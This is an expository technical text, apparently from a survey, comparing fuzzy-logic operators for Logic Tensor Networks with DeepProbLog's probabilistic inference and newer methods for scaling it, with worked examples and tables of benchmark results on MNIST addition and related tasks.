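Changing the aggregator can reduce the influence of rules that are already satisfied. The "for all" formula with p = 2, which LTNs commonly use, multiplies each example's gradient by the example's distance from full truth, so the clear road has a weight of 0.09 and the violation in the first column a weight of 0.64. The logarithm of a product does not reduce the influence of satisfied rules in this way, because it divides the gradient by the degree of truth, and dividing by 0.91 barely changes it.

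For that case, van Krieken and colleagues propose sigmoidal implications, which pass the value I of an existing implication through an S-shaped curve. In the version they mostly use, the result is

((1 + e^(s/2)) · S(s · (I − ½)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1)

where S is the sigmoid and s sets how steep the curve is. The other terms rescale the result so that 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so most of the gradient comes from cases in which the network is undecided.

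With s = 9 and the Reichenbach implication, the downward push on the condition falls from 0.9 to 0.20 on the clear road and rises from 0.70 to 1.09 in the real violation. On the clear road, the push to lower a is still nine times the push to raise c, but that example now has much less influence. The curve's flat lower end would also weaken the push on a completely violated rule. Combining the curve with the logarithm solves this, because dividing by a degree of truth near 0 makes the push large again.

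### Testing the operators on digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST with labels for only 1% of the images. The network had to learn from the other 99% through rules. In the first task, it also predicted whether two images show the same digit, and the rules connected the two predictions:

- if both images show a 0, they show the same digit, and likewise for the other nine digits;
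- if the first image shows a 0 and the two show the same digit, the second shows a 0, and likewise for the others;
- if x shows the same digit as y, then y shows the same digit as x.

The second task used pairs of digits that add up to 9, with rules that also needed "or" and "exists". The rules were added to the training objective as a logic loss. A network trained on the labelled images alone recognised 95.2% of test digits, with a spread of 0.2, and took 35 minutes to train. Adding the rules raised the training time to 1 hour and 52 minutes.

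The first experiments took every operator from the same t-norm. The product versions used the logarithm for "for all". The table gives the percentage of digits recognised.

| All operators from | Same digit, S-implication | Same digit, R-implication | Sum of 9, S-implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.3 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Product | 96.5 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 94.9 | 95.2 |

Of the three, only the product with the Reichenbach implication clearly improved on training without rules. In the sum-of-9 task, the Łukasiewicz gradient was zero throughout the run, so the rules had no effect. The comparison favours the product somewhat, because its rule penalty had a weight of 10, while the others' penalties had a weight of 1.

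The researchers then took a mixed set of operators that had done well in early trials and replaced one operator at a time, keeping the rest fixed. They tested replacements for "and" and "or" on the sum-of-9 task, and replacements for "for all" and the implications on the same-digit task.

| Operator replaced | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "for all" | 86.6 | 96.3 | 78.2 |
| "and" and "or" | 20.4 | 20.3 | 97.0 |
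| S-implication | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| R-implication | 90.5 | 93.6 | 96.0 |

Łukasiewicz was the worst choice for "for all" and the best for "and" and "or". This is largely because a sum of two or three values often stays in the range where the gradient is nonzero, while a sum over a batch almost never does. The drop to 20.3% with the product "and" and "or" is harder to explain, since they reached 96.1% on the same task when the other operators also came from the product. An operator that works well in one combination can therefore do badly in another.

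The researchers also recorded how much of the gradient lowered the truth values of the rules' conditions and how much raised those of their conclusions. With the Reichenbach implication, 91% of the total gradient lowered conditions, and 98% of that was correct according to the true labels. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because two random images both show a 0 in only about one in a hundred pairs, so lowering such a condition at random is correct 99% of the time. With Goguen, 99% of the gradient raised conclusions, and almost none of that was correct.

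Although lowering the truth value of a rule's condition may be uninformative most of the time, the network did worse without it. The Gödel R-implication treats conclusions exactly as Łukasiewicz does but never lowers a condition, and it reached 90.5%, compared with 96.0% for Łukasiewicz.

The best results came from a mixture that used the logarithm of the product for "for all", a generalised mean with p = 1.5 for "exists" and a sigmoidal Reichenbach implication. For "and" and "or" it used the Yager operators, a family with an adjustable exponent that ranges from Łukasiewicz to Gödel. With plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser, this mixture reached 97.7% on the sum-of-9 task, and 98.0% with both sets of rules.

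Such a mixture no longer obeys ordinary logical laws. In classical logic, "if a, then c" is equivalent to "not a, or c", but here, when a and c are both 0.5, the first has a degree of truth of 0.91 and the second 0.79. The gain in accuracy should also be judged against ladder networks, a semi-supervised method which the paper cites and which reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled images and no logical rules.

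### A comparison with a different winner

The Goguen implication, which did very badly in these tests, performed best in Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar's *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021), which compared four sets of operators: Gödel with Kleene-Dienes, the product with Reichenbach, the product with Goguen, and Łukasiewicz.

They began with a theoretical test of how well each choice keeps tautologies true. A tautology such as "if A, then A" should be true whatever the truth value a of A. With the Reichenbach implication, its value is 1 − a + a², which averages 0.83 as a runs from 0 to 1. With Goguen or Łukasiewicz, it is always 1. Across a range of tautologies, Łukasiewicz preserved truth best and Gödel was generally the weakest.

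The first practical task again used MNIST. One network learned to read digits from labelled images. Two others learned to predict the last digit of the sum and of the product of the digits in two images, using only 5,000 unlabelled pairs and rules such as "if the first image shows a 3 and the second a 5, the sum is 8". The second task was text chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases. Its rules forbid impossible sequences, such as the start of a noun phrase followed directly by the continuation of a verb phrase. The figures are percentages correct for the digits and arithmetic, and F1 scores (a standard measure of accuracy, out of 100) for text chunking.

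| Task | Gödel | Product, Reichenbach | Product, Goguen | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,000 labels | 95.0 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Arithmetic, 1,000 labels | 87.3 | 76.9 | 88.0 | 75.9 |
| Arithmetic, 25,000 labels | 91.5 | 90.1 | 91.8 | 82.3 |
| Text, 10% of the data | 70.8 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 76.8 |
| Text, all of the data | 85.5 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 87.6 |

The Gödel and Łukasiewicz columns report results for modified versions of those methods. Training with Gödel was unstable and inaccurate until Medina Grespan and colleagues started it from a network already trained with the product and Goguen operators. Łukasiewicz gave an untrained network almost no gradient, so they replaced its "and" with a sum of the truth values. When results varied a lot between runs, they added more runs and averaged the best three.

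The two studies probably differ on Goguen because their rules played different roles in training. In the arithmetic task, the networks for sums and products could learn only from the conclusions of rules, and a digit classifier trained on its own labels supplied fairly reliable conditions. This suits Goguen's implication, which concentrates on conclusions. In the same-digit task, the network was often unsure of the conditions, and Goguen then increased the truth values of false conclusions. Medina Grespan and colleagues also note that they expressed the labelled data in the same logic as the rules, while van Krieken and colleagues kept a standard loss for the labels.

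That choice explains why the t-norm matters so much in the text task. With 10% of the data, the rules added only 0.7 points to the product-Goguen score, while the gap between Gödel and the product was about 9 points without any rules. Most of the variation in the table's text scores therefore comes from how well the model learns from ordinary labels under each t-norm.

In the arithmetic task, training the networks in stages did slightly better than training them all together. The researchers trained the digit classifier first, used it to label the unlabelled pairs, and then trained the other two networks on those labels. With 25,000 labelled digits, this raised arithmetic accuracy with the product t-norm to 93.0%. The staged method works only when the conditions of a rule fully determine its conclusion, as they do in addition.

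### Stabilising the product

Since the product is the strongest all-round choice, most repairs start from it. Stable product logic is the LTN combination described earlier, with the product for "and" and "or" and generalised means for "for all" and "exists". It also moves values slightly away from the ends of the range before applying an operator. Rinaldi and Serafini give the two adjustments, for a small number ε:

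- (1 − ε) · a + ε, which keeps values at or above ε;
- (1 − ε) · a, which keeps values at or below 1 − ε.

The first adjustment keeps the program from dividing by 0 or taking the logarithm of 0. It also gives the product a nonzero gradient when both inputs are exactly 0, but this gradient is only about as large as ε, so it does little to speed up learning.

Their library, sLTN (Structural Logic Tensor Networks), uses the stable product by default and offers other options. One rounds off the sharp corners of operators such as the Łukasiewicz "and", which leaves a slight gradient where there was none. Another replaces the product with a power mean that comes close to √(a · b). When both inputs are 0.1, each derivative of √(a · b) is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the product. However, this operator is not a t-norm, because combining a fully true statement with one of value 0.04 gives 0.2, whereas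 a t-norm would give 0.04.

The two comparisons give conflicting results for Goguen, the library's default implication. Users whose rules have unreliable conditions have good reason to try Reichenbach too, which takes one line of code.

### Moving the whole calculation to logarithms

Taking the logarithm of a product works only for a "for all" at the outermost level of a formula. In "all u have property P, or all v have property Q", each "for all" would return a logarithm, but the product "or" takes numbers between 0 and 1. Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023) solve this in *logLTN* by keeping every value as a logarithm throughout.

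"And" then becomes addition. For "or" and "exists", logLTN uses a function called LogMeanExp. For logarithms x₁, …, xₙ and a setting α, it is

(1/α) · log((e^(αx₁) + … + e^(αxₙ)) / n)

This is equivalent, when converted back to ordinary degrees of truth, to the generalised mean with exponent α that LTNs already use for "exists". A more common function, LogSumExp, leaves out the division by n, so its result can exceed the permitted range. With α = 1, two fully true statements joined by "or" would have a degree of truth of 2, and in the experiments whole sets of rules reached about 150.

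"Not" has no convenient form in logarithms, so the program first rewrites each formula until "not" applies only to single predicates. It then calculates the logarithm of 1 − x from the network's raw output z, as log x − z, to avoid a rounding problem. For z = 20, single precision rounds x to exactly 1, which makes the logarithm of 1 − x minus infinity, while log x − z gives −20. Rewriting the formulas changes the degree of truth of some of them. Badreddine and colleagues prove, for the version with an exact maximum as "or", that it can lower the value but never raise it, so if a rewritten rule is well satisfied, the original is too.

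The last change is to "for all", which takes the mean of the logarithms instead of their sum. With a sum, a rule that covers more objects has more weight. One task was to sort 801 tissue samples into five clusters. A rule that every sample belongs to some cluster covers 801 objects, while a rule that every cluster contains some sample covers only five. With the ordinary product version, the second rule had little effect and clusters were left empty.

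The table compares logLTN with the product and with two settings of the stable product. The clustering score is 1 for perfect agreement with the true groups and about 0 for chance. The addition task uses two-digit numbers and 1,500 training examples. The object task has 59 object types, labels for 5% of the training data, and rules about which objects can be parts of others.

| | Clustering | Addition, % correct | Object types, % correct | Broken part-of rules |
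|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.37 | 88.4 ± 1.0 | 53.4 | 16,313 |
| Stable product, p = 2 | 0.71 | 62.8 ± 37.2 | 1.9 | 1,196 |
| Stable product, p = 6 | 0.62 | 30.5 ± 34.2 | 34.5 | 24,325 |
| logLTN | 0.71 | 88.3 ± 0.8 | 55.5 | 10,708 |

logLTN is no better than the ordinary product on addition, which has a single rule, but it does better when a model has to balance several rules. Results for the stable product vary so widely because some runs failed to learn. The 2022 LTN results for the same task varied much less, partly because they left out the worst third of the runs.

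The network trained with the stable product and p = 2 broke by far the fewest rules, but it was almost useless. It had learned to assign objects to types that few rules mention, such as "background", and to predict that no object is part of another, so nearly every rule had a false condition and counted as satisfied. This is the same effect as with a = c = 0.1, but across a whole model. A low count of broken rules therefore indicates success only if accuracy is also high.

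### Adding noise to Gödel logic

Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, prove that applying Gödel logic and rounding the result gives the same answer as rounding the inputs and applying ordinary logic. This holds for every formula built from "and", "or" and "not", as long as no value lies exactly on the boundary between true and false. The product and Łukasiewicz t-norms lack this property. For example, if two statements both have the value 0.6, both round to true, so their "and" should also round to true. Gödel gives 0.6, which does, but the product gives 0.36 and Łukasiewicz gives 0.2, which both round to false.

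They also prove that each training step changes only one variable. If the formula is an "and" of several "or" clauses and is still false, that variable belongs to a false clause. Older programs for solving logic puzzles also flip one variable at a time as they search for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. Gradient descent on Gödel logic is therefore a discrete search and can get stuck as other discrete searches do.

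Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of the formula (a or b) and (not a, or c), with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first clause has the lower value, 0.4, so training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second clause has the lower value, so training lowers a again. So a hovers around 0.5 forever, although raising b or c would satisfy the formula. From random starting values, gradient descent solved this formula 88.8% of the time.

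Daniele and van Krieken's remedy, the Gödel Trick, adds random noise. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) describes a program that stores each variable as a logit, the number that a sigmoid would turn into a value between 0 and 1, and adds fresh noise to every logit at each step. In the example, the noise sometimes lifts b above a. Training then raises b, and once b is high enough to satisfy the first clause by itself, a can fall.

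The noise also connects Gödel logic to probability. Each noisy draw makes every variable either true or false, and the share of draws that satisfy the formula estimates its probability. Probabilistic models calculate that probability exactly, but the computation required can grow very quickly with the number of variables. Daniele and van Krieken report that the method works well on standard logic puzzles and on Visual Sudoku, in which the digits are images. They did not compare it directly with probabilistic methods, so it is still uncertain how well it could replace them while using less computation.

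### Choosing operators in practice

The product t-norm gives every input a gradient, and its loss on labelled data matches standard practice. Both comparisons found that, of the t-norms used alone to derive all the operators, the product worked best. However, long rules need logarithms or means to keep the gradient from fading, and a rule's degree of truth depends on how many parts it has. Ten conditions that are each 0.9 true combine to only 0.35, so the degree of truth is hard to interpret as a measure of how well the network obeys the rule.

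Łukasiewicz operators preserve the most logical laws and treat all inputs equally, which makes them easy to analyse. They are a reasonable option inside short rules, where they did very well as part of a mixture. When used as a "for all" over a batch, they give an untrained network no gradient to learn from.

Gödel operators suit problems in which the final answer must be strictly true or false, because their values keep their meaning after rounding and do not fade in deeply nested formulas. However, training with them is slow, because each step learns from only one input, and it tends to get stuck. Users should expect to need either noise or a partly trained network.

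The operator for "for all", called the aggregator, deserves the most attention because van Krieken and colleagues found that it affected accuracy more than anything else. Several of the operator combinations they tried gave lower accuracy than training without rules, so that is the first baseline to compare any choice with.

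## How does DeepProbLog reason with uncertain predictions?

DeepProbLog treats a network's outputs as probabilities and combines them using the rules of probability, so designers do not have to choose a t-norm or exponent. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of all the situations in which it is true. This total, called a weighted model count, can require far more computation than fuzzy logic does.

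DeepProbLog's reasoning comes from ProbLog, which De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced in 2007. ProbLog adds probabilities to Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules that the user can query.

### Possible worlds

Manhaeve and colleagues explain ProbLog with a burglar alarm. The program contains four facts with probabilities:

- there is a burglary: 0.1
- there is an earthquake: 0.2
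- Mary hears the alarm if it rings: 0.5
- John hears the alarm if it rings: 0.4

It also contains three rules. A burglary sets off the alarm, an earthquake sets off the alarm, and a person calls if the alarm rings and that person hears it.

Each fact is true or false independently of the others. Choosing a truth value for every fact gives a possible world, and the rules determine everything else in that world. Anything the rules can't derive counts as false, so Mary never calls without an alarm, even without a rule that forbids it. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its choices. For example, the world in which there is a burglary but no earthquake, and Mary hears the alarm but John doesn't, has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024.

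To find the probability that Mary calls, ProbLog can ignore John. That leaves eight worlds, and Mary calls in three of them:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |

The total is 0.14, and a shorter calculation gives the same answer. The alarm stays silent only if there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake, so Mary calls with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14.

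ProbLog also allows choices with more than two outcomes. For instance, a programmer can assign probability 0.4 to no earthquake, 0.4 to a mild one and 0.2 to a severe one.

### Neural predicates

In ProbLog, the probabilities are numbers in the program. DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of them. A neural predicate such as digit(X, D) names a network, its input X and the list of possible values for D, here 0 to 9. The network produces a score for each value, s₀ to s₉, and a softmax layer turns the scores into probabilities:

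pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₀) + … + e^(s₉))

The results are positive and add up to 1, so ProbLog can use them like the probabilities of any other choice with ten outcomes. For a yes-or-no concept, a single sigmoid output is enough.

The program for MNIST addition needs only the declaration of this predicate and one rule, which in slightly simplified form is:

sum(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.

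The sign ":-" means "if" and each comma means "and". In words, images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows a digit A, Y shows a digit B, and Z equals A + B.

### From a program to a probability

In an extended account of DeepProbLog, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) work through the calculation for an image of a 0 and an image of a 1, where the query is whether the two digits sum to 1.

1. **Instantiate the program.** ProbLog works backwards from the query and keeps only what could help to prove it. Two digits can add up to 1 only as 0 + 1 or 1 + 0, so it drops the digits from 2 to 9. The network then processes both images. In the example, it gives the first image 0.8 for "0" and 0.1 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.6 for "1".
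2. **Rewrite the result as a formula without variables.** The sum is 1 exactly when the first image is a 0 and the second a 1, or the first is a 1 and the second a 0.
3. **Compile the formula into a decision diagram.** This puts the formula into a form in which "or" can become addition and "and" can become multiplication.
4. **Evaluate the diagram from the bottom up.** The probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

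The alarm shows why the third step is necessary. Its formula is "Mary hears, and there is a burglary or an earthquake". Adding 0.1 and 0.2 for the "or" gives 0.3, which is too high because it counts the worlds with both events twice. The compiler can rewrite the "or" as "there is an earthquake, or there is no earthquake but a burglary". These two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities can be added: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Similarly, the parts of every "and" must share no facts so that their probabilities can be multiplied.

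DeepProbLog uses sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which have both properties. A diagram can also reuse a partial result in several places, which often makes it much smaller than a list of all the worlds. Researchers call this third step knowledge compilation.

The diagram depends on the query but not on the probabilities, so DeepProbLog can store it and reuse it with new network outputs. For one-digit addition, 19 diagrams, one for each possible sum, cover all the training data. Reuse saves a lot of time, since instantiating and compiling a query took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 0.002 seconds for running the network and evaluating the diagram. For a simplified poker game, the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tried, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

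### How the derivatives reach the network

Training raises P, the probability that the program gives to the correct answer for an example, usually by reducing the loss −log P. This requires the derivative of P with respect to every network output.

DeepProbLog gets these derivatives from the same diagram by replacing each probability with a pair, consisting of the probability and its derivatives. Pairs follow their own rules of addition and multiplication:

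(a, a′) + (b, b′) = (a + b, a′ + b′)

(a, a′) × (b, b′) = (a · b, b · a′ + a · b′)

These are the sum and product rules of calculus. Mathematicians call a set of values with suitable addition and multiplication a semiring, and this one is the gradient semiring. A learnable probability p enters the diagram with a derivative of 1 with respect to itself and 0 with respect to every other parameter. Its negation enters as 1 − p, with a derivative of −1 with respect to p.

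Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with a game. A player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. A network must recognise heads and tails in images, but the training data give only wins and losses. The program must also learn the share of red balls. Suppose the network currently gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the program estimates the share of red balls at 0.5. The evaluation then runs as follows.

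| Part of the diagram | Probability | Derivative for coin 1 | Derivative for coin 2 | Derivative for red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin 2 is tails and the ball is red | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Coin 2 is heads, or the line above | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Coin 1 is tails, and the line above | 0.06 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Coin 1 is heads, or the line above | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The last line gives the chance of winning, 0.96, and its three derivatives. The first coin affects the result only if the second is tails and the ball is blue. The probability of that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is the derivative for the first coin. The derivative for the second coin is only 0.05, because the first coin is probably heads, and then the second makes no difference.

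If the player won, training raises all three values slightly. If the player lost, the program gave the actual outcome a probability of only 0.04. Differentiating the logarithm then divides the derivatives by 0.04 instead of 0.96, which makes the gradient 24 times as large. Training now lowers the values, and most of the change is to the first coin's value.

The derivative for the ball changes the estimated share of red balls directly. The derivatives for the coins go to the network, where the chain rule carries them on to each internal number θ:

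dLoss/dθ = dLoss/dP · Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ) · (∂pᵢ/∂θ)

The diagram gives ∂P/∂pᵢ, and ordinary neural network software gives ∂pᵢ/∂θ. Neither calculation depends on how the other is implemented, so a programmer can use any network with a suitable output layer.

For MNIST addition, DeepProbLog calculates P by multiplying the two digit probabilities for each pair with the right total, then adding the products. A Logic Tensor Network with p = 1 averages the same products. Because DeepProbLog adds the products, a perfect classifier gets a value of 1, and training doesn't require gradually raising an exponent.

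### The early experiments

With thousands of training examples, DeepProbLog's accuracy on MNIST addition was close to that of the later Logic Tensor Network. Manhaeve and colleagues also tried much smaller training sets. With 300 one-digit sums, DeepProbLog reached 67.2%, compared with 23.6% for a plain network. The spread between runs was 25 points, so some runs probably learned very little. With 150 two-digit sums, DeepProbLog reached 72.7%, compared with 0.8% for the plain network.

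They then took a digit classifier trained only on one-digit sums and put it into a program for two-digit sums. Without further training, the program got 93.4% of the sums right, compared with 95.2% for a model trained on two-digit sums. The classifier had scored 97.2% on one-digit sums, and two-digit sums have twice as many digits to read, so one would expect at most about 0.972² = 94.5%.

Other tasks left gaps in a program for a network to fill. For sorting, the program contained the bubble sort algorithm, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, but a network had to learn when to swap them. The training data contained only unsorted lists and their sorted versions. DeepProbLog sorted lists of 8 and 64 numbers perfectly for every training list length from 2 to 6. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system for filling gaps in programs, also sorted them perfectly after training on lists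 of 2 or 3, but after training on lists of 4 its accuracy fell to 49% on 8 numbers and 21% on 64. DeepProbLog's training time rose from 11 seconds for lists of 2 to 245 seconds for lists of 6.

In the word problems, the program had to calculate an answer from three numbers in a short text. Networks read the text and chose the order of the numbers, the first operation, whether to swap the intermediate result with the remaining number, and the second operation. DeepProbLog learned from only the final answers and solved between 96% and 97% of the problems, about the same as differentiable Forth.

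The last of the 2018 tasks combined perception with unknown probabilities in the program. The player tosses a coin and draws a ball from each of two urns, and wins if the balls match or if the coin shows heads and at least one ball is red. From 256 games, the model learned to recognise the coin and the colours, as well as the coin's bias and the mixture of balls in each urn, and it then predicted all 64 test games correctly. The perception was easy, though, because each colour was a set of three numbers and the coin tosses were represented by MNIST digits, with even digits as heads.

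Learnable probabilities also have a more practical use in training with noisy labels. In their 2019 experiments, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the sums in the training data with random numbers and added a rule to the program that each label is random with an unknown probability. When 80% of the labels were random, the program got 73.2% of test sums right, compared with 46.4% without the rule and 8.8% for a plain network. It also estimated the share of random labels at 80.3%.

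Results were poor on some of the other new tasks. In one, each picture contained two coins, and the label indicated only whether they showed the same side. Of 100 runs, 56 failed to solve the task and 33 solved it but learned unintended meanings for the concepts, for instance by swapping heads and tails. Only 11 found the intended solution. Adding ten examples with one coin labelled raised that number to 92. Exact probabilities can't prevent such mix-ups, because swapping heads and tails for both coins leaves the probability of "same" unchanged.

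### Why exact inference is hard

Images of two N-digit numbers have 10^(2N) possible readings, or 10,000 for two-digit numbers and 100 million for four-digit numbers. Compilation can often avoid going through these readings one by one, but no known method can do so for every formula.

Weighted model counting is hard because it includes ordinary counting. If every fact has a probability of ½, all worlds are equally likely, and a formula's probability is the fraction of worlds that satisfy it. A program that computes this probability can therefore count the formula's solutions. This makes weighted model counting #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. Even deciding whether the count is zero is the satisfiability problem, which has no known fast general method.

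Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, point out that the formula from DeepProbLog's second step, which lists all the ways to prove the query, can grow exponentially before compilation begins. The compiled diagram can then grow exponentially too.

The difficulty depends on how the concepts are connected as well as how many there are. In a 9 × 9 Sudoku, each cell must differ from 20 others, which gives 810 pairwise rules. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), no existing compiler can handle them. Even 6 × 6 boards are too hard for SDDs, and only the best compilers for less restricted diagrams can handle them.

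A program can add uncertain numbers column by column, as schoolchildren do, instead of considering every pair of whole numbers. Only a carry of 0 or 1 passes from one column to the next, so the program starts at the right and keeps just two probabilities after each column, one for each value of the carry. Each column involves 2 carries and 100 pairs of digits, so adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 20,000 small steps instead of 10^200. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that SDDs work well on this version for numbers of up to 100 digits.

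Derkinderen and colleagues note that the version with carries came into use in 2023. Results on "MNIST addition" from different papers may therefore involve computations of very different difficulty. *DeepProofLog* (2025) also uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building up small, reusable partial results. Its exact version matched the accuracy of earlier exact systems and trained much faster.

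### Keeping only the best proofs

Scallop, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps only the *k* most likely proofs of a query. The query that Mary calls has two proofs, an earthquake with good hearing (probability 0.10) and a burglary with good hearing (0.05). With *k* = 1, Scallop keeps only the first and returns 0.10 instead of the exact 0.14. Both the amount of computation and the error depend on *k*, but the user can't tell from *k* alone how large the error is.

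Discarding proofs also affects learning, because a discarded proof contributes no gradient (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026, *CASPER*). If the digits in two images sum to 3 and k is 1, training reinforces only the pair of digits that the network already considers most likely. A high exponent for "exists" causes a similar problem in a Logic Tensor Network.

### Learning to predict the answer

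A-NeSI, by van Krieken and colleagues (2023), trains a second network to estimate the result of the inference. Adding known digits is easier than working out which digits could have produced a given sum, so the method generates random concept values, applies the rules to get their labels, and trains the second network on these examples. An optional symbolic check can set the probability of impossible answers to zero.

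After that, each estimate takes about the same time however large the search space is. But the second network can be wrong, and it gives no bound on its error.

### Guided search with bounds

DPNL, an algorithm by Valentin and colleagues, avoids writing out the proofs. It chooses a value for one concept at a time. After each choice, a procedure called an oracle checks whether the values chosen so far guarantee the answer or rule it out. If so, the algorithm skips the combinations of values for the remaining concepts.

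Suppose two two-digit numbers have the sum 63. If the algorithm has chosen 5 and 9 as the last digits, the sum would end in 4, so it can skip all 100 combinations of first digits. Only 10 of the 100 pairs of last digits pass this check. An oracle that often returns "undecided" slows the search but doesn't change the result.

The search can also stop early and return a lower and an upper bound. In the alarm example, the bounds start at 0 and 1. Mary fails to hear the alarm with probability 0.5, which lowers the upper bound to 0.5. The probability that she hears it and there is an earthquake is 0.10, which raises the lower bound to 0.10. The probability that she hears it but there is neither an earthquake nor a burglary is 0.36, which lowers the upper bound to 0.14. If the search stops here, the true value lies between 0.10 and 0.14. Scallop with k = 1 would also give 0.10, but without the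 upper bound.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on sums of two N-digit numbers. Each cell gives the percentage of correct sums and the reasoning time per training example. For A-NeSI, the table shows the most accurate of three variants.

| N | DeepProbLog, exact | DPNL, exact | DPNL, stopped early | Scallop, best proofs | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.0 (0.48 s) | 91.0 (0.03 s) | 91.2 (0.006 s) | 82.6 (0.02 s) | 89.5 (0.02 s) |
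| 3 | timed out | 87.4 (0.48 s) | 86.4 (0.03 s) | 75.2 (0.95 s) | 78.0 (0.02 s) |
| 4 | timed out | 83.2 (6.1 s) | 82.7 (0.27 s) | timed out | 65.8 (0.03 s) |
| 8 | timed out | timed out | 72.3 (1.9 s) | timed out | 70.2 (0.01 s) |

Stopping early barely reduced DPNL's accuracy at up to four digits. At eight digits, DPNL's results varied by 26 points between runs, compared with 2 points for A-NeSI, so its small lead there is weak evidence that it is more accurate. Scallop's results varied by 21 points between runs at two digits and 26 points at three.

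The comparison is somewhat unfair to A-NeSI because all methods trained only briefly, except at eight digits, where they trained for longer. Van Krieken and colleagues had reported 92.6% for A-NeSI at four digits after 100 passes through the data. Another result in the paper containing this comparison also calls for caution. On a task of identifying plants from their leaves, DPNL scored 81% and DeepProbLog 43%, although both calculate the same probability exactly, so the difference must come from some other part of the set-up.

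### Faster hardware

DeepProbLog originally evaluated its diagrams on an ordinary processor, one example at a time. KLay, by Maene, Derkinderen and Martires (2025), rearranges a compiled diagram so that a graphics processor can evaluate many parts of it at once. Lobster (2026) does something similar for programs in Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog.

These systems speed up each training step but don't shrink the diagram. If compilation never finishes, the graphics processor has nothing to evaluate. Valentin and colleagues therefore see faster hardware and better search as complementary.

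### Where exact methods stop

The table lists the largest sizes that exact methods completed in tests from 2026 and the next size at which they failed.

| Task | Exact method | Completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two N-digit numbers | DeepProbLog | 2 digits | 3 digits |
| Add two N-digit numbers | DPNL | 4 digits | 8 digits |
| Add two N-digit numbers, with carries | DeepSoftLog | 100 digits | 256 digits |
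| Add n single digits | DeepProbLog | 2 digits | 16 digits |
| Count valid Sudoku boards | best general compilers | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 |
| Find a path on a game map | DeepProbLog | none | 12 × 12 |

The third, fourth and last rows come from Konathala and colleagues, who allowed five seconds per training example. The other tests had different limits, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

A faster computer would not raise the limit in the second row by much, because each extra digit multiplied DPNL's time by 13 to 16. Even at the lower rate, eight-digit numbers would take about two days per training example. Training also sets a stricter limit than a single query does. When Valentin and colleagues used random digit probabilities, with no network to train, ProbLog began to fail only at seven digits.

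The third row shows how much a better formulation can achieve. DeepSoftLog, by Maene and De Raedt (2023), reaches 100 digits because its developers wrote the carries into the program by hand. Konathala and colleagues point out that this doesn't transfer to adding a long list of single digits, where DeepSoftLog timed out beyond 16. For that task, a program could use a different shortcut and keep a running total, which has only 9,217 possible values even for 1,024 digits. The general systems fail here because they don't find such shortcuts by themselves, and no comparable shortcut is known for Sudoku.

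On long sums, misread digits limit accuracy even if the inference is exact. For adding two N-digit numbers, *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) gives the ceiling for a classifier that reads 99% of digits correctly as 0.99^(2N), which is 92% for four-digit numbers and 13% for 100-digit numbers. Even DeepSoftLog's 28% on 100-digit numbers corresponds to about 99.4% accuracy per digit.

Approximate methods scale to larger problems. In the tests by Konathala and colleagues, A-NeSI could still train on sums of 1,024 single digits, taking about 17 minutes per pass through the data.

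### Learning without exact probabilities

A gradient can point in a useful direction even if the probability it comes from is wrong. The approximation that needs the least computation splits the rules into small groups, calculates each group's probability separately and multiplies the results, as if the groups had no concepts in common. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* found that this can be very inaccurate. For Sudoku, combining SDDs this way estimated the number of valid boards as close to zero.

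Yet networks trained with this approximation recognised close to 99% of the digits in Sudoku boards, about as many as networks trained with more accurate methods. They also did well at judging whether all the objects in a picture were different.

They did much worse on arithmetic, where nearly half of the runs failed to converge, probably because of the carry. If a program handles each column separately, it can derive the last digit of a sum using a carry of 1 and the digit before it using a carry of 0. Since the columns don't have to agree on the carry, the sum gives the network much weaker evidence about the individual digits.

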